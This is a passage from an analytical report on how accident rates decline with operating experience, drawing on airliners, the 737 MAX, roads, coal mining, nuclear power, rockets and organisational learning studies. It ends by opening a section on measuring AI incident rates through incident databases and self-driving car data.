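| Generation | Share of flights, 2006–2015 | Fatal rate | Share of flights, 2016–2025 | Fatal rate |
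|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5% | 1.1 to 1.7 | 0.5% | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| 3 | 59.5% | 0.20 | 46% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.10 | 53.5% | 0.04 |

The combined rate falls by 57–62%, close to the 60% that Boeing reports. Improvement within generations 3 and 4 accounts for 38–47% of that fall, and the retirement of generation 2 for 40–52%. The remaining 10–13% comes from flights shifting from generation 3 to generation 4 aircraft.

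These shares only roughly separate the effect of better aircraft from other causes. Some of the improvement within a generation came from better aircraft, because airlines replaced older 737s with safer ones within generation 3, and retrofitted equipment also lowers a generation's rate. Part of the benefit from retiring generation 2 came from which airlines still flew it, rather than from the aircraft themselves. Still, the calculation shows that fly-by-wire cannot explain most of the recent decline, because generation 3 improved without it and the shift to generation 4 contributed little.

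### The three ages of safety

The rival explanation is that people and organisations changed. In 1998 the safety researchers Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden divided the history of safety management into three ages. In the technological age, as Derbyshire and Day summarise it, people believed that technical failures caused most accidents and that repairing the machine would solve the problem. In the human-factors age, attention widened to the people operating the machine. In the organisational age that followed, investigators came to see human error and technical failure more as consequences than as causes, according to *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*, from Australia's radiation safety regulator, ARPANSA.

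Airbus's 2026 report has a chart that places a similar sequence along the falling accident rate. Technical improvements come at the beginning, human factors from the 1970s and organisational factors from the 1990s. Two practices represent the later stages:

- **Crew resource management** trains pilots to share information, check each other's actions and challenge a captain who is making a mistake. It became standard in the 1980s.
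- **Safety management systems** give an organisation formal procedures for finding and reducing risks, and make named people accountable for them.

In its report for 2015, Airbus attributes the fall to better simulators, airports, air traffic control and weather forecasting, and to better governance of airlines and authorities, as well as to technology.

Safety management systems cannot explain the steep improvement of the 1960s, because airlines did not yet have them. But airlines introduced both generation 3 aircraft and crew resource management during the 1980s, so timing alone cannot show whether one or both reduced the accident rate. The chart also doesn't compare airlines that adopted only one of them.

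Comparing aircraft generations over the same years is more informative. Only generation 3 had fatal losses of control in 2016–2025. Better training and management should help crews whichever generation they fly, so they do not readily explain this difference unless the airlines flying generation 4 also had better training or management. But envelope protection cannot explain why generation 3's rate of these accidents fell from about 0.08 per million in the decade to 2016 to 0.06 in the decade to 2025. Training, management or newer models within the generation could have caused that fall, though it represents only a few accidents.

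### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main counterexample to the idea that each new aircraft is safer than the last. It had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Wild notes that its airframe began as a much smaller aircraft. The engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose even higher when it was already high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down in those conditions so that the MAX would handle like its predecessor.

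MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018, a faulty reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. After the crash, Boeing told airlines how crews should respond, but the MAX stayed in service, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the FAA let it return in November 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it could activate.

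Boeing's chart gives the following lifetime rates, per million departures:

| Type | Fatal hull losses | Rate of fatal hull loss |
|---|---|---|
| 737-300 to -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |
| A320neo family | 1 | 0.04 |

The MAX's rate is more than three times that of the series it succeeded and equal to that of the 737s introduced in the 1980s. The A320neo family, which also got new engines at about the same time, has a much lower rate. But the MAX's rate is based on only two fatal accidents in about 7.4 million departures, which is weak statistical evidence. An aircraft with a true rate of 0.08 per million departures would have two or more fatal accidents over that many departures about 12% of the time. The stronger evidence that the MAX was more dangerous is that the same new software forced both aircraft into fatal dives.

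The crashes also show a weakness in statistics by accident type, which can put accidents with the same basic cause in different categories. Boeing's regional tables list the Ethiopian crash under system failure but show no such failure in Asia and the Pacific, so the Lion Air crash must be under another heading, evidently loss of control. Airbus's definition of loss of control excludes accidents due mainly to a system failure, so its 91% figure could miss crashes that faulty automation causes.

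Both MAX losses happened within two years of its entry into service, and Boeing records none since. The lifetime rate of 0.27 therefore averages a short, very dangerous start and several later years with no fatal crashes. Decades of experience with earlier 737s had not exposed the fault, because those aircraft did not have MCAS.

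## Do other industries show the same decline?

Accident rates have fallen in most industries with long records, but usually more slowly than for airliners. Deaths per mile on US roads took about 23 years to halve and deaths per miner in US coal mines about 24, compared with seven to nine years for airliners. The road and mining rates also stopped falling or rose for years at a time. Romney Duffey and John Saull propose a single curve for all industries, but much of its apparent fit comes from the way they scale the data.

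### Duffey and Saull's universal curve

Duffey and Saull start from a "learning hypothesis": with each unit of experience, the error rate falls in proportion to its own size. With a floor added, this gives the exponential decline described earlier. Duffey (2008), in *New Laws of Practice for Learning and Error Correction*, writes it as

E* = e^(−3N*)

where

E* = (λ − λₘ) / (λ₀ − λₘ) and N* = ε / ε_T.

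λ is the failure rate after an amount of experience ε, λ₀ is the starting rate, λₘ is the lowest rate achieved and ε_T is the maximum experience. E* is therefore the share of the total improvement still to come. Halfway to the maximum experience it is 22%, and at the maximum it is 5%.

The constant 3 comes from a fit to about 800 data points spanning some 200 years. Duffey (2009) lists the sources, which include US car deaths, coal-mining deaths, railway injuries, oil spills, airline near misses, rocket launches, Canadian cataract operations and the destruction of German V-1 flying bombs in 1944. The measure of experience is the number of flights for airline crashes, the amount of oil shipped for spills, and launch and burn time for rocket failures.

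Duffey also proposes a common floor of about one error per 200,000 hours of experience, derived partly from fatal airline accidents. If these are flying hours, airlines are already far below it. Airbus's rate for 2025 was 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights. Even if every flight lasted only an hour, that would be about 55 times lower than the floor.

Some industries do not fit the curve. Duffey and Saull (2003), in *Errors in technological systems*, concluded that all their data, including shipping losses and medical errors, followed universal learning curves. But by 2009 Duffey listed both as systems without significant learning. Individual surgeons got better at cataract and heart operations with practice, but harmful errors across medicine showed no clear decline. Ship losses stayed close to one per thousand ship-years in data from 1800 to 1950 and from 1972 to 1997, despite major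 changes in ship design.

### How the scaling helps the curve fit

E* is defined so that every series starts at 1 and reaches 0 at its lowest rate, and N* is also rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The curve for any industry that improved will therefore run from the top left of the chart to the bottom right, so only the shape in between can test the theory. Pooling 800 points adds less evidence than it seems to, because the rescaling has already removed the differences in starting rate, lowest rate and speed of decline that a universal law should explain.

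The constant also depends on when the data stop. If a failure rate follows an exponential curve exactly and its constant is 3 after 30 million flights, its constant is 6 after 60 million, because ε_T has doubled. Duffey allows ε_T to be either the most experience achieved or the experience at which the rate reached its minimum, so an analyst can choose whichever value fits better.

The choice matters in practice. Duffey and Saull (2009), in *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk*, fit separate exponentials to three large sets of marine data. Multiplying each fitted learning rate by the total experience in the data gives the constant that should equal 3:

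| Data | Total experience | Experience constant in the fit | Implied value of "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil spills, 1973–2000 | 68,000 million tonnes of oil | 21,600 million tonnes | 3.1 |
| World ship losses, 1972–1998 | Nearly 1 million ship-years | 600,000 ship-years | About 1.6 |
| US ship losses, 1800–1971 | 11,706 ship-years | 213 ship-years | 55 |

Only the oil spills show the same decline. US ship losses would too if ε_T were about 640 ship-years, but using that value would leave out about 95% of the recorded experience.

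The decline in US ship losses may not reflect learning. Duffey and Saull had no record of how many ships were afloat, so they counted only the years sailed by ships that sank, grouped by age at sinking. In their sample table for the 1850s, one ship sank after 4 years, which makes one loss in 4 ship-years, and two sank after 6 years, which makes two losses in 12. In each group, losses divided by ship-years equal one divided by the age, so this rate falls with age whatever sailors learned. The fitted curve starts at about 0.9 losses per ship-year, close to the 1 that ships lost in their first year would produce.

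Duffey also reports a match with laboratory experiments on skills such as tossing balls at a target and writing upside down. But Duffey calculated the plotted points from power laws that the psychologists Stevens and Savin had fitted to the results, not from the original measurements. If points from a power law can appear to fit an exponential, the comparison cannot show which curve is right. The match is also loose, because halfway through practice the exponential gives an E* of 0.22, while the power laws give values from 0.18 for typesetting to 0.40 for learning syllables.

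### US road deaths

Road deaths allow a direct test because the record is long. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the US highway agency, gives 24.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1921 and 1.19 in 2024. Duffey's chart uses only 1966 to 1998. Over those years, the universal curve is within about 15% of the actual rate every year if the 1998 rate of 1.58 is the floor. But the rate had fallen below that floor, to 1.08, by 2014.

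The universal curve fits poorly over the longer period. The next table applies it to 1921–2014, using miles driven since 1900 as experience and the 2014 rate as the floor. The power law passes through the same first and last points, with an exponent of 0.52.

| Year | Actual deaths per 100 million miles | Universal curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 10.89 | 21.9 | 6.4 |
| 1960 | 5.06 | 17.6 | 3.4 |
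| 1980 | 3.35 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 1.53 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The universal curve is between 2 and 3.5 times too high. The power law is too low by 12–42%, which is poor but much closer. No single constant makes the exponential fit, because matching the 1940 rate requires a value of about 26 and matching the 2000 rate requires about 6.

Neither formula accounts for interruptions in the decline. The death rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966 and did not drop below its 1961 level until 1970. Annual mileage grew by 50% over those nine years, so Americans were gaining driving experience faster than ever, yet the rate did not improve. The decline resumed after 1966, when Congress first authorised federal safety standards for cars, and the rate then halved about every 20 years.

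A second reversal began after 2014. The rate rose from 1.08 that year to 1.19 in 2016, fell to 1.11 in 2019 and then jumped to 1.38 in 2021. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles but 7% more people died. The cars on the road cannot have become that much more dangerous in one year, so most of the jump must have come from changes in who was driving, where and how.

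The rate has since fallen back. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 for 2025, still slightly above the 2014 figure. NHTSA's next estimate, *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, compared with 1.05 a year earlier. The rate halved every 23 years on average from 1921 to 2025, but there was no net improvement between 2014 and 2025.

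### US coal mining

MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, from the US mine safety agency, records 3,242 deaths in 1907 and 8 in 2025. Much of that drop reflects the industry's decline, because the number of miners fell by a factor of 11. Annual deaths per thousand miners fell from 3.9 in 1906–1910 to 0.15 in 2021–2025, halving about every 24 years. The number of miners is a cruder measure of exposure than hours worked, and it has included office workers since 1973, which makes the later rates look slightly lower.

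The improvement came unevenly:

| Period | Deaths per 1,000 miners per year |
|---|---|
| 1906–1910 | 3.9 |
| 1926–1930 | 3.1 |
| 1950–1954 | 1.4 |
| 1964–1968 | 1.8 |
| 1972 | 0.96 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.15 |

The rate rose by 22% between the early 1950s and 1964–1968, then almost halved by 1972, before the count included office workers. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968, and Congress passed a much stricter safety law the following year. Accumulated experience can't explain the sudden drop, because experience, measured in miner-years since 1900, grew by only about 2% between 1966 and 1972.

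### Nuclear accidents

For nuclear power, whether the accident rate has declined depends on which accidents are counted. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, examined events that cost at least $20 million in 2013 prices. Their fitted rate fell from about 0.016 events per operating reactor per year in 1970 to about 0.002 in 2014, halving every 14 years. The count includes accidents at fuel plants and other supporting facilities, although the rate is calculated per reactor.

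A single step down fits these data better than a smooth decline. When Wheatley and colleagues fitted the years before and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster separately, neither period had a statistically significant trend, but the fitted rate fell from about 0.010 before the disaster to 0.004 after it. An earlier analysis, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), found that the incident rate fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl and suggested new safety measures worldwide as the likely reason.

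Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, tested for learning directly. They modelled the accident rate as an exponential function of accumulated reactor-years and applied it to two lists:

- **The Guardian's list** gave 16 events at power reactors rated at level 2 or above on the seven-level international scale. It showed no significant learning, and the rate stayed at about 0.001 per reactor-year. Without the first two years of data, the estimated trend even pointed slightly upwards.
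- **Benjamin Sovacool's list** gave 99 events that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. For these data they added a second exponential term to allow for faster early learning. The rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, a halving time of about 36 years.

Over those 47 years, reactor experience grew about 150-fold while the accident rate on Sovacool's list fell by a factor of 2.5. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.18, well below the 0.3 that NIST associates with a minimally effective test programme.

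Both lists rely on what governments, companies and the press disclosed. Sovacool's list has 13 events per thousand reactor-years for the United States and about 4 for other countries, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors were less safe or their events were better reported. If small events were reported more thoroughly over time, the lists would also understate the improvement.

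Severe nuclear accidents are too rare to show any trend. Rose and Sweeting count four core meltdowns at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years, treating the three at Fukushima as one. That is about one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548. A 1975 US government study had predicted one per 20,000.

Accidents can also become less frequent without a matching fall in harm. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median loss dropped from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but very large losses became more common relative to moderate ones. In the distribution they fitted to the later period, an accident is still 28% as likely to exceed ten times a given loss as it is to exceed the loss itself. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in their database.

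### Where new rockets and reactors start

Rockets show most clearly what happens when a new design enters service, because they fail often enough for a pattern to appear within a few dozen flights. Europe's Ariane 4 failed on 3 of its 116 flights between 1988 and 2003. Its successor, Ariane 5, self-destructed less than a minute into its first flight in 1996 because guidance software reused from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's greater horizontal speed.

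| Ariane 5 flights | Years | Failures | Partial failures | Share that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1996–2004 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 21–117 | 2005–2023 | 0 | 1 | 1% |

Ariane 5's early failure rate was therefore well above that of the rocket it replaced, and closer to that of the original Ariane 1, which failed on two of its first five flights. Two complete failures in 20 flights would still happen about 9% of the time at Ariane 4's average rate, so this case alone is only suggestive. Japan's H3 also failed on its first flight, in 2023, although its predecessor, the H-IIA, failed once in 50 flights.

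Experience can carry over from one rocket to the next, however. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three flights. The much larger Falcon 9 used an improved version of the same engine and delivered its main payload on each of its first 18 flights before failing on the 19th in 2015.

The Space Shuttle's accident record gives no evidence that its risk fell, despite long runs of successful flights. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th of 135 flights and Columbia on the 113th, one in each half of the programme. Seals had eroded on flights before the Challenger accident, and foam had struck the heat shield on flights before the Columbia accident. NASA kept flying without removing either fault, so more flights meant more chances for an accident without making the Shuttle safer.

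The evidence for reactors is weaker. Wheatley and colleagues did not compare designs because second-generation reactors dominate the fleet. Early experimental reactors had several serious accidents, including core damage at Simi Valley, California, in 1959 and at a demonstration reactor in Monroe, Michigan, in 1966. Some lessons were applied to later designs. For example, after an accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho, regulators required power reactors to be designed so that a rise in power tends to slow the nuclear reaction. This gives some reason to expect later designs to start out safer, but there are no comparable accident rates to confirm it.

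### Technologies that leave no long curve

Long accident records exist only for technologies that people kept using. Hydrogen airships stopped carrying passengers after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, so nobody can know how safe they would have become after 50 more years. Concorde had one fatal crash in fewer than 100,000 flights and retired three years later, partly for commercial reasons. Rose and Sweeting leave Simi Valley and Monroe out of their accident rates for power reactors because those reactors were experimental. Studies of long records therefore tend to overstate how often dangerous technologies become safe.

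The same selection can create a decline within an industry. Suppose half of all new rocket designs fail on 1% of flights and half on 10%, and engineers never improve any of them. The average failure rate starts at 5.5%. If companies abandon every design that fails within its first 20 flights, 82% of the good designs survive but only 12% of the bad ones. The survivors' average failure rate is then 2.2%, so customers are better off even though no design has become more reliable.

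An industry can survive without becoming safer. People kept using merchant ships and hospitals even without a clear fall in ship losses or medical errors, because they had no good substitute.

### Halving times compared

| Technology and event | Exposure | Period | First rate | Latest rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, failures and partial failures | Flights | 1996–2004 to 2005–2023 | 20% | 1% | About 3 years |
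| Airliners, fatal accidents, generation 1 to 4 | Flights | 1981 to 2025 | 2.45 per million | 0.04 per million | 7.4 years |
| Nuclear events costing at least $20 million | Reactor-years | 1970 to 2014 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 14 years |
| US road deaths | Vehicle-miles | 1921 to 2025 | 24.08 per 100 million | 1.10 per 100 million | 23 years |
| US coal-mining deaths | Miners employed per year | 1906–1910 to 2021–2025 | 3.9 per 1,000 | 0.15 per 1,000 | 24 years |
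| Nuclear events on Sovacool's list | Reactor-years | 1963 to 2010 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 36 years |
| Nuclear events at level 2 or above | Reactor-years | 1956 to 2011 | 0.001 | 0.001 | No clear decline |
| Ship losses | Ship-years | 1800 to 1997 | About 1 per 1,000 | About 1 per 1,000 | No clear decline |

The Ariane 5 figure is based on only five events, and the rows measure harms of very different severity. Even so, the two technologies with the fastest declines are both built by a few manufacturers and operated by trained professionals, and investigators examine each serious failure in detail. Engineers can then correct a design fault on every later rocket or across a whole fleet of aircraft. New rockets also fail often at first, so their most common faults show up quickly.

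Safety improves more slowly on roads and in mines, probably because it depends on many separate people and places. The United States has about 240 million licensed drivers, and a lesson from one driver's crash does not automatically reach the rest. Nuclear power is harder to explain, since it has professional operators and detailed investigations but shows a slow or undetectable decline on two of the three measures. One possible reason is that the number of reactors levelled off around 1990, so fewer new designs entered service and experience accumulated more slowly in percentage terms.

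These features are only rough guides, because the speed of improvement varies as much within an industry as between industries. In the early twentieth century, the death rate in US coal mines was falling at a pace that would halve it in about 60 years, but between the mid-1960s and 1972 the pace was fast enough to halve it in about 7 years.

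## How does operating experience lead to fewer accidents?

An accident leads to a lower accident rate only if people find its cause, change a design or procedure, and get other operators to make the same change. Studies of airlines, railroads and rocket launches suggest that organisations learn from their own failures and from other organisations' experience, but a flaw in a common statistical method makes some of these results less certain. When a new product replaces an old one, organisations usually keep the lessons in regulations and general training but often lose those specific to the old design.

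### From one accident to a correction

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

Pilots and controllers had known about the danger for years. Airliners and helicopters came close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, according to voluntary reporting data cited by FlightGlobal. FLYING reports that 85 of these encounters were extremely close, about two a month. After an earlier near miss in which an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, a local working group recommended moving or removing Route 4, the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision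 Investigation*.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its first findings on 11 March 2025, six weeks after the crash. It urged the FAA to ban helicopters from part of Route 4 when airliners were using a particular runway, and the FAA closed that part of the route. The NTSB held hearings from 30 July to 1 August and adopted its final report in January 2026. It found that the causes included the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and the FAA's failure to review such routes regularly or act on earlier recommendations. That same month, the FAA issued an interim rule with further restrictions.

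People had detected and reported the hazard long before the midair collision over the Potomac River, but the FAA changed the route only after 67 people had died. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports. The final report made 50 recommendations. On 27 July 2026 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), said in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that all of them were necessary to prevent another such accident, but some remained open.

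It is too early to tell whether these changes have reduced the accident rate, because collisions near any one airport are so rare. The whole process can also take years. Terrain warning did make crashes rarer, but more than nine years passed between the 1995 crash near Cali and the final US deadline for fitting the enhanced system.

A correction can also fail to spread. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) cites the Air France Concorde that crashed in 2000. British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them.

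Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours* distinguishes four ways a company can learn from failures: analysing its own accidents, copying what another company did after an accident, adopting recommendations from outside investigators, and following new regulations. The Concorde change depended on one airline copying another. In Washington, outside investigators made the recommendations and a regulator had the power to impose them on everyone.

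### Whose failures do organisations learn from?

Researchers usually say that an organisation has learned if its failure rate falls as it gains experience, after allowing for other factors such as its size. Haunschild and Sullivan tested this with 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. An incident is an event that affected or could have affected safety but did not cause serious injury or substantial damage. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. They used regression to predict each airline's accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures.

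Airlines that had experienced more accidents and incidents had slightly lower rates afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference between airlines, reduced the predicted rate by about 0.2 per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. The variety of causes mattered more:

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in later rate per 100,000 departures | Share of average rate |
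|---|---|---|
| Number of past accidents and incidents | −0.2 | 5% |
| Variety of causes within each event | −0.88 | 22% |
| Variety of causes across events | −1.66 | 41% |

The average rate gives small airlines as much weight as large ones. Medium-sized regional airlines had 8.78 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 1.18 for the 12 largest airlines. Variety in the causes of accidents and incidents had no measurable benefit for the largest airlines.

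One airline's experience suggests why variety in accidents might help an organization learn. A pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft, and within a year maintenance staff at the same airline forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Each accident looked like one person's mistake until the airline compared them and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had encouraged both.

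Airlines whose past accidents had varied causes later had fewer errors by pilots, flight attendants, ground crew and maintenance staff, but no fewer equipment faults. This makes sense if airlines can retrain their own staff but depend on manufacturers to redesign equipment.

Airlines with several types of aircraft seemed to learn from the rest of the industry. Their accident and incident rates fell as the total distance flown by all airlines grew. But that total rises every year, so Haunschild and Sullivan could not separate the effect of other airlines' experience from that of general improvements in technology or regulation.

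Railroads also appear to learn from both their own experience and that of others. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, the performance it was aiming for. Railroads benefited more from their own operating and accident experience when their accident rate was close to that level, and more from the experience of others when it was far from it. Baum and Dahlin suggest that a company refines its existing methods while results match its aims, and looks elsewhere when they do not.

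The third study, *Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), separates the effects of past failures and past successes in organisations that launch rockets into orbit. It covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. It used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to relate each launch's chance of failure to the organisation's record. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again, but that there was little significant learning from success.

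### How random data can look like learning

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists all three studies as examples of a common method that can seem to show learning where there is none. The standard form of the method predicts each outcome from two running totals, the organisation's past successes and its past failures.

Suppose that a company's rockets fail purely at random. Between one failure and the next, the total number of successes grows while the total number of failures stays the same, so each failure comes when the success total is at its highest for that run. A regression of failure on the two totals therefore tends to show past successes making failure more likely and past failures making it less likely. The totals also never settle around a stable average, so chance patterns too often pass standard significance tests.

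*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates the problem using records of 41,704 US liver transplants. Under the standard method, each earlier death at a hospital appeared to reduce the next patient's risk of dying within a day by 0.17 percentage points. When deaths were assigned to patients at random, the same method showed a reduction of 0.35 points, about twice as large.

A more reliable method uses only a fixed number of recent operations. Applied to about 112,000 transplants, it showed little evidence of learning. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk was slightly higher.

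The rocket study is the most vulnerable to this criticism, because it uses separate totals for successes and failures and its main result is close to what random data produce. The main airline result is less vulnerable, because it concerns the variety of causes and uses a three-year window instead of an ever-growing total. The original results may still be right, since the studies' other variables may have reduced the bias. But the evidence that organisations learn more from failure than from success is weaker than the published significance tests suggest.

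### Where lessons are stored and how fast they fade

An organisation can store a lesson in a design, a regulation or industry standard, a training course, a maintenance manual, or the memory of its staff. A redesigned part keeps working even if everyone forgets why engineers changed it. Knowledge that depends on staff memory needs renewing because people forget and leave.

The best-known estimates of forgetting come from manufacturing. In 1990, Linda Argote and colleagues estimated that US shipyards building Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War would have kept only about 3% of their production knowledge after a year without production. Peter Thompson later reanalysed the records and found much slower forgetting. Both estimates concern productivity, which depends heavily on workers' current skills, so they may overstate how quickly safety lessons disappear.

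Madsen and Desai estimated that after one year, launch organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, organisations would lose half their knowledge from failures in about six years and half their knowledge from successes within eight months. These estimates come from the same model as the study's other results, so the same statistical doubts apply.

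Haunschild and Sullivan compared several assumptions about how long past accidents and incidents influence an airline. The best-fitting assumption gave full weight to the previous year, two-thirds to the year before, one-third to the year before that, and none to anything older. But the main results changed little under other assumptions, so we can't tell from the data exactly how fast the influence fades.

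People do not always use a lesson that has been written down. The Alnabru rail yard in Oslo had operated for nearly forty years without a serious accident when, on 24 March 2010, an operator mistakenly released a track brake. A set of empty container wagons rolled out of control down to the harbour. The safety rules required staff to apply the parking brake whenever a train stood for more than four hours. *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) reports that investigators found staff did not know about this rule and had never followed it.

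### Near-miss reporting

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and hazards confidentially to a system run by NASA. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* explains that analysts rank near misses by risk, identify their causes and recommend changes. This analysis can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone, and near misses provide far more data than accidents do. In 2011, Norwegian railways recorded about 500 incidents for every accident.

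Evidence is mixed on whether organisations learn from near misses and small failures. US airlines whose past incidents were more varied tended to have fewer later ones. But Madsen and Desai's study found that space launch organisations learned little from near misses and small failures, according to strategy+business. In 2002, a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. The following year, the same kind of failure destroyed Columbia and killed its crew. Investigators then examined 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

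The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. Elvik and Voll found that incident reports on Norway's main railways rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. The increase could mean that hazards had become more common, or that staff had become better at spotting them or more willing to report them. Accidents did not increase similarly, which is evidence against a large rise in danger, but the data were not enough to determine which explanation was right.

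Many reported incidents also have little potential to cause harm. Norwegian trains passed stop signals almost 700 times a year between 2006 and 2011, most often because a faulty signal had turned red when the track ahead was clear. None of these events caused a collision.

### Why learning slows when accidents become rare

In 2001 the safety researcher René Amalberti argued that the safest systems stop improving at a risk of roughly one disaster per 10 million operations. The few remaining accidents have little in common, so each gives less guidance for preventing the next. Amalberti therefore expected little further progress from simply adding more rules and incident reports. A chart in Amalberti's *Patient Safety, Present and Future* puts scheduled airlines, nuclear power and European railways near this limit, beside the words "No system beyond this point".

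When fatal accidents are already rare, ten years without one is weak evidence that new safety measures worked. Elvik and Voll estimated that Norwegian railways had a rate of 0.17 fatal train accidents a year in 2011, or about one every six years, excluding accidents at level crossings and people struck on the track. At that rate, the chance of a decade without a fatal train accident is 18%. If new safety measures halved the risk, the chance would rise to 43%.

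Safety equipment can also encourage people to take less care. On most Norwegian lines, automatic brakes stop a train that approaches a red signal too fast. One driver told researchers that drivers sometimes rely on this system to stop the train. The equipment still makes collisions less likely, but it would reduce the risk more if drivers were as careful as before.

These difficulties do not set a fixed limit on safety. In Norway, railway accidents of all types per train-kilometre fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011. Elvik and Voll noted an increase after 2007, but the numbers were too small to show that the long decline had ended. Airlines have also become safer than the limit Amalberti proposed. Airbus's fatal accident rate for 2025 is about one per 11 million flights, and its ten-year average for fourth-generation aircraft is about one per 25 million. Even allowing for the small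 number of accidents, the fourth generation's true rate is probably below one per 10 million.

### Which lessons survive a new product?

The answer depends on how closely the lesson is tied to the old product.

| Where the lesson is stored | Does it survive? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations and industry standards | Usually, if they cover the new product | The US terrain-warning rule applied to old and new aircraft |
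| General training | Usually | Crew resource management is useful in any airliner |
| Designs | Only in the parts that engineers reuse | SpaceX improved Falcon 1's engine for Falcon 9 |
| Training for one product | Only where the new product works the same way | Experience with older 737s did not prepare pilots for MCAS |
| Maintenance manuals | Only for parts and procedures that stay the same | A check on engine covers is useful only if the new engine has similar covers |
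| People | If they stay and work on the new product | Experienced companies' new rockets fail less often than those of new companies |

Rockets provide the clearest evidence that some experience carries over. The Space Review found that companies new to rocketry failed on 57% of their second launches and 33% of their third. Experienced companies failed on about 33% of their first launches of a new rocket. Comparing these with new companies' third launches understates the advantage of experience, because some of the weakest new companies had gone out of business by then.

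Experienced companies may owe part of this advantage to reused designs rather than to their staff. The US Atlas B reached orbit on its first attempt, but it was an improved version of the Atlas A missile, which had taken three attempts to fly successfully, according to another article in The Space Review. Entirely new rockets have a worse record. Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* reports that half of those introduced since 1990 failed on their first flight, although only 3 of the 10 introduced since 2000 did.

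Reusing a design can also carry an old assumption into conditions where it is no longer true, as when Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's guidance software. A part's good record therefore applies to a new product only if that product uses the part in similar conditions.

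## Can an AI accident rate be measured, and what do self-driving cars show?

Public databases of AI incidents record only some failures and not how much AI is used, so researchers cannot use them to calculate an accident rate or tell whether AI is becoming safer. Self-driving cars are the best-measured exception. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but Waymo's rate did not clearly fall between its first 7 million miles and its first 271 million.

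### Why incident databases cannot give a learning curve

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm from AI, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a similar monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count depends on how often AI causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. A rising count could come from an increase in any of these.

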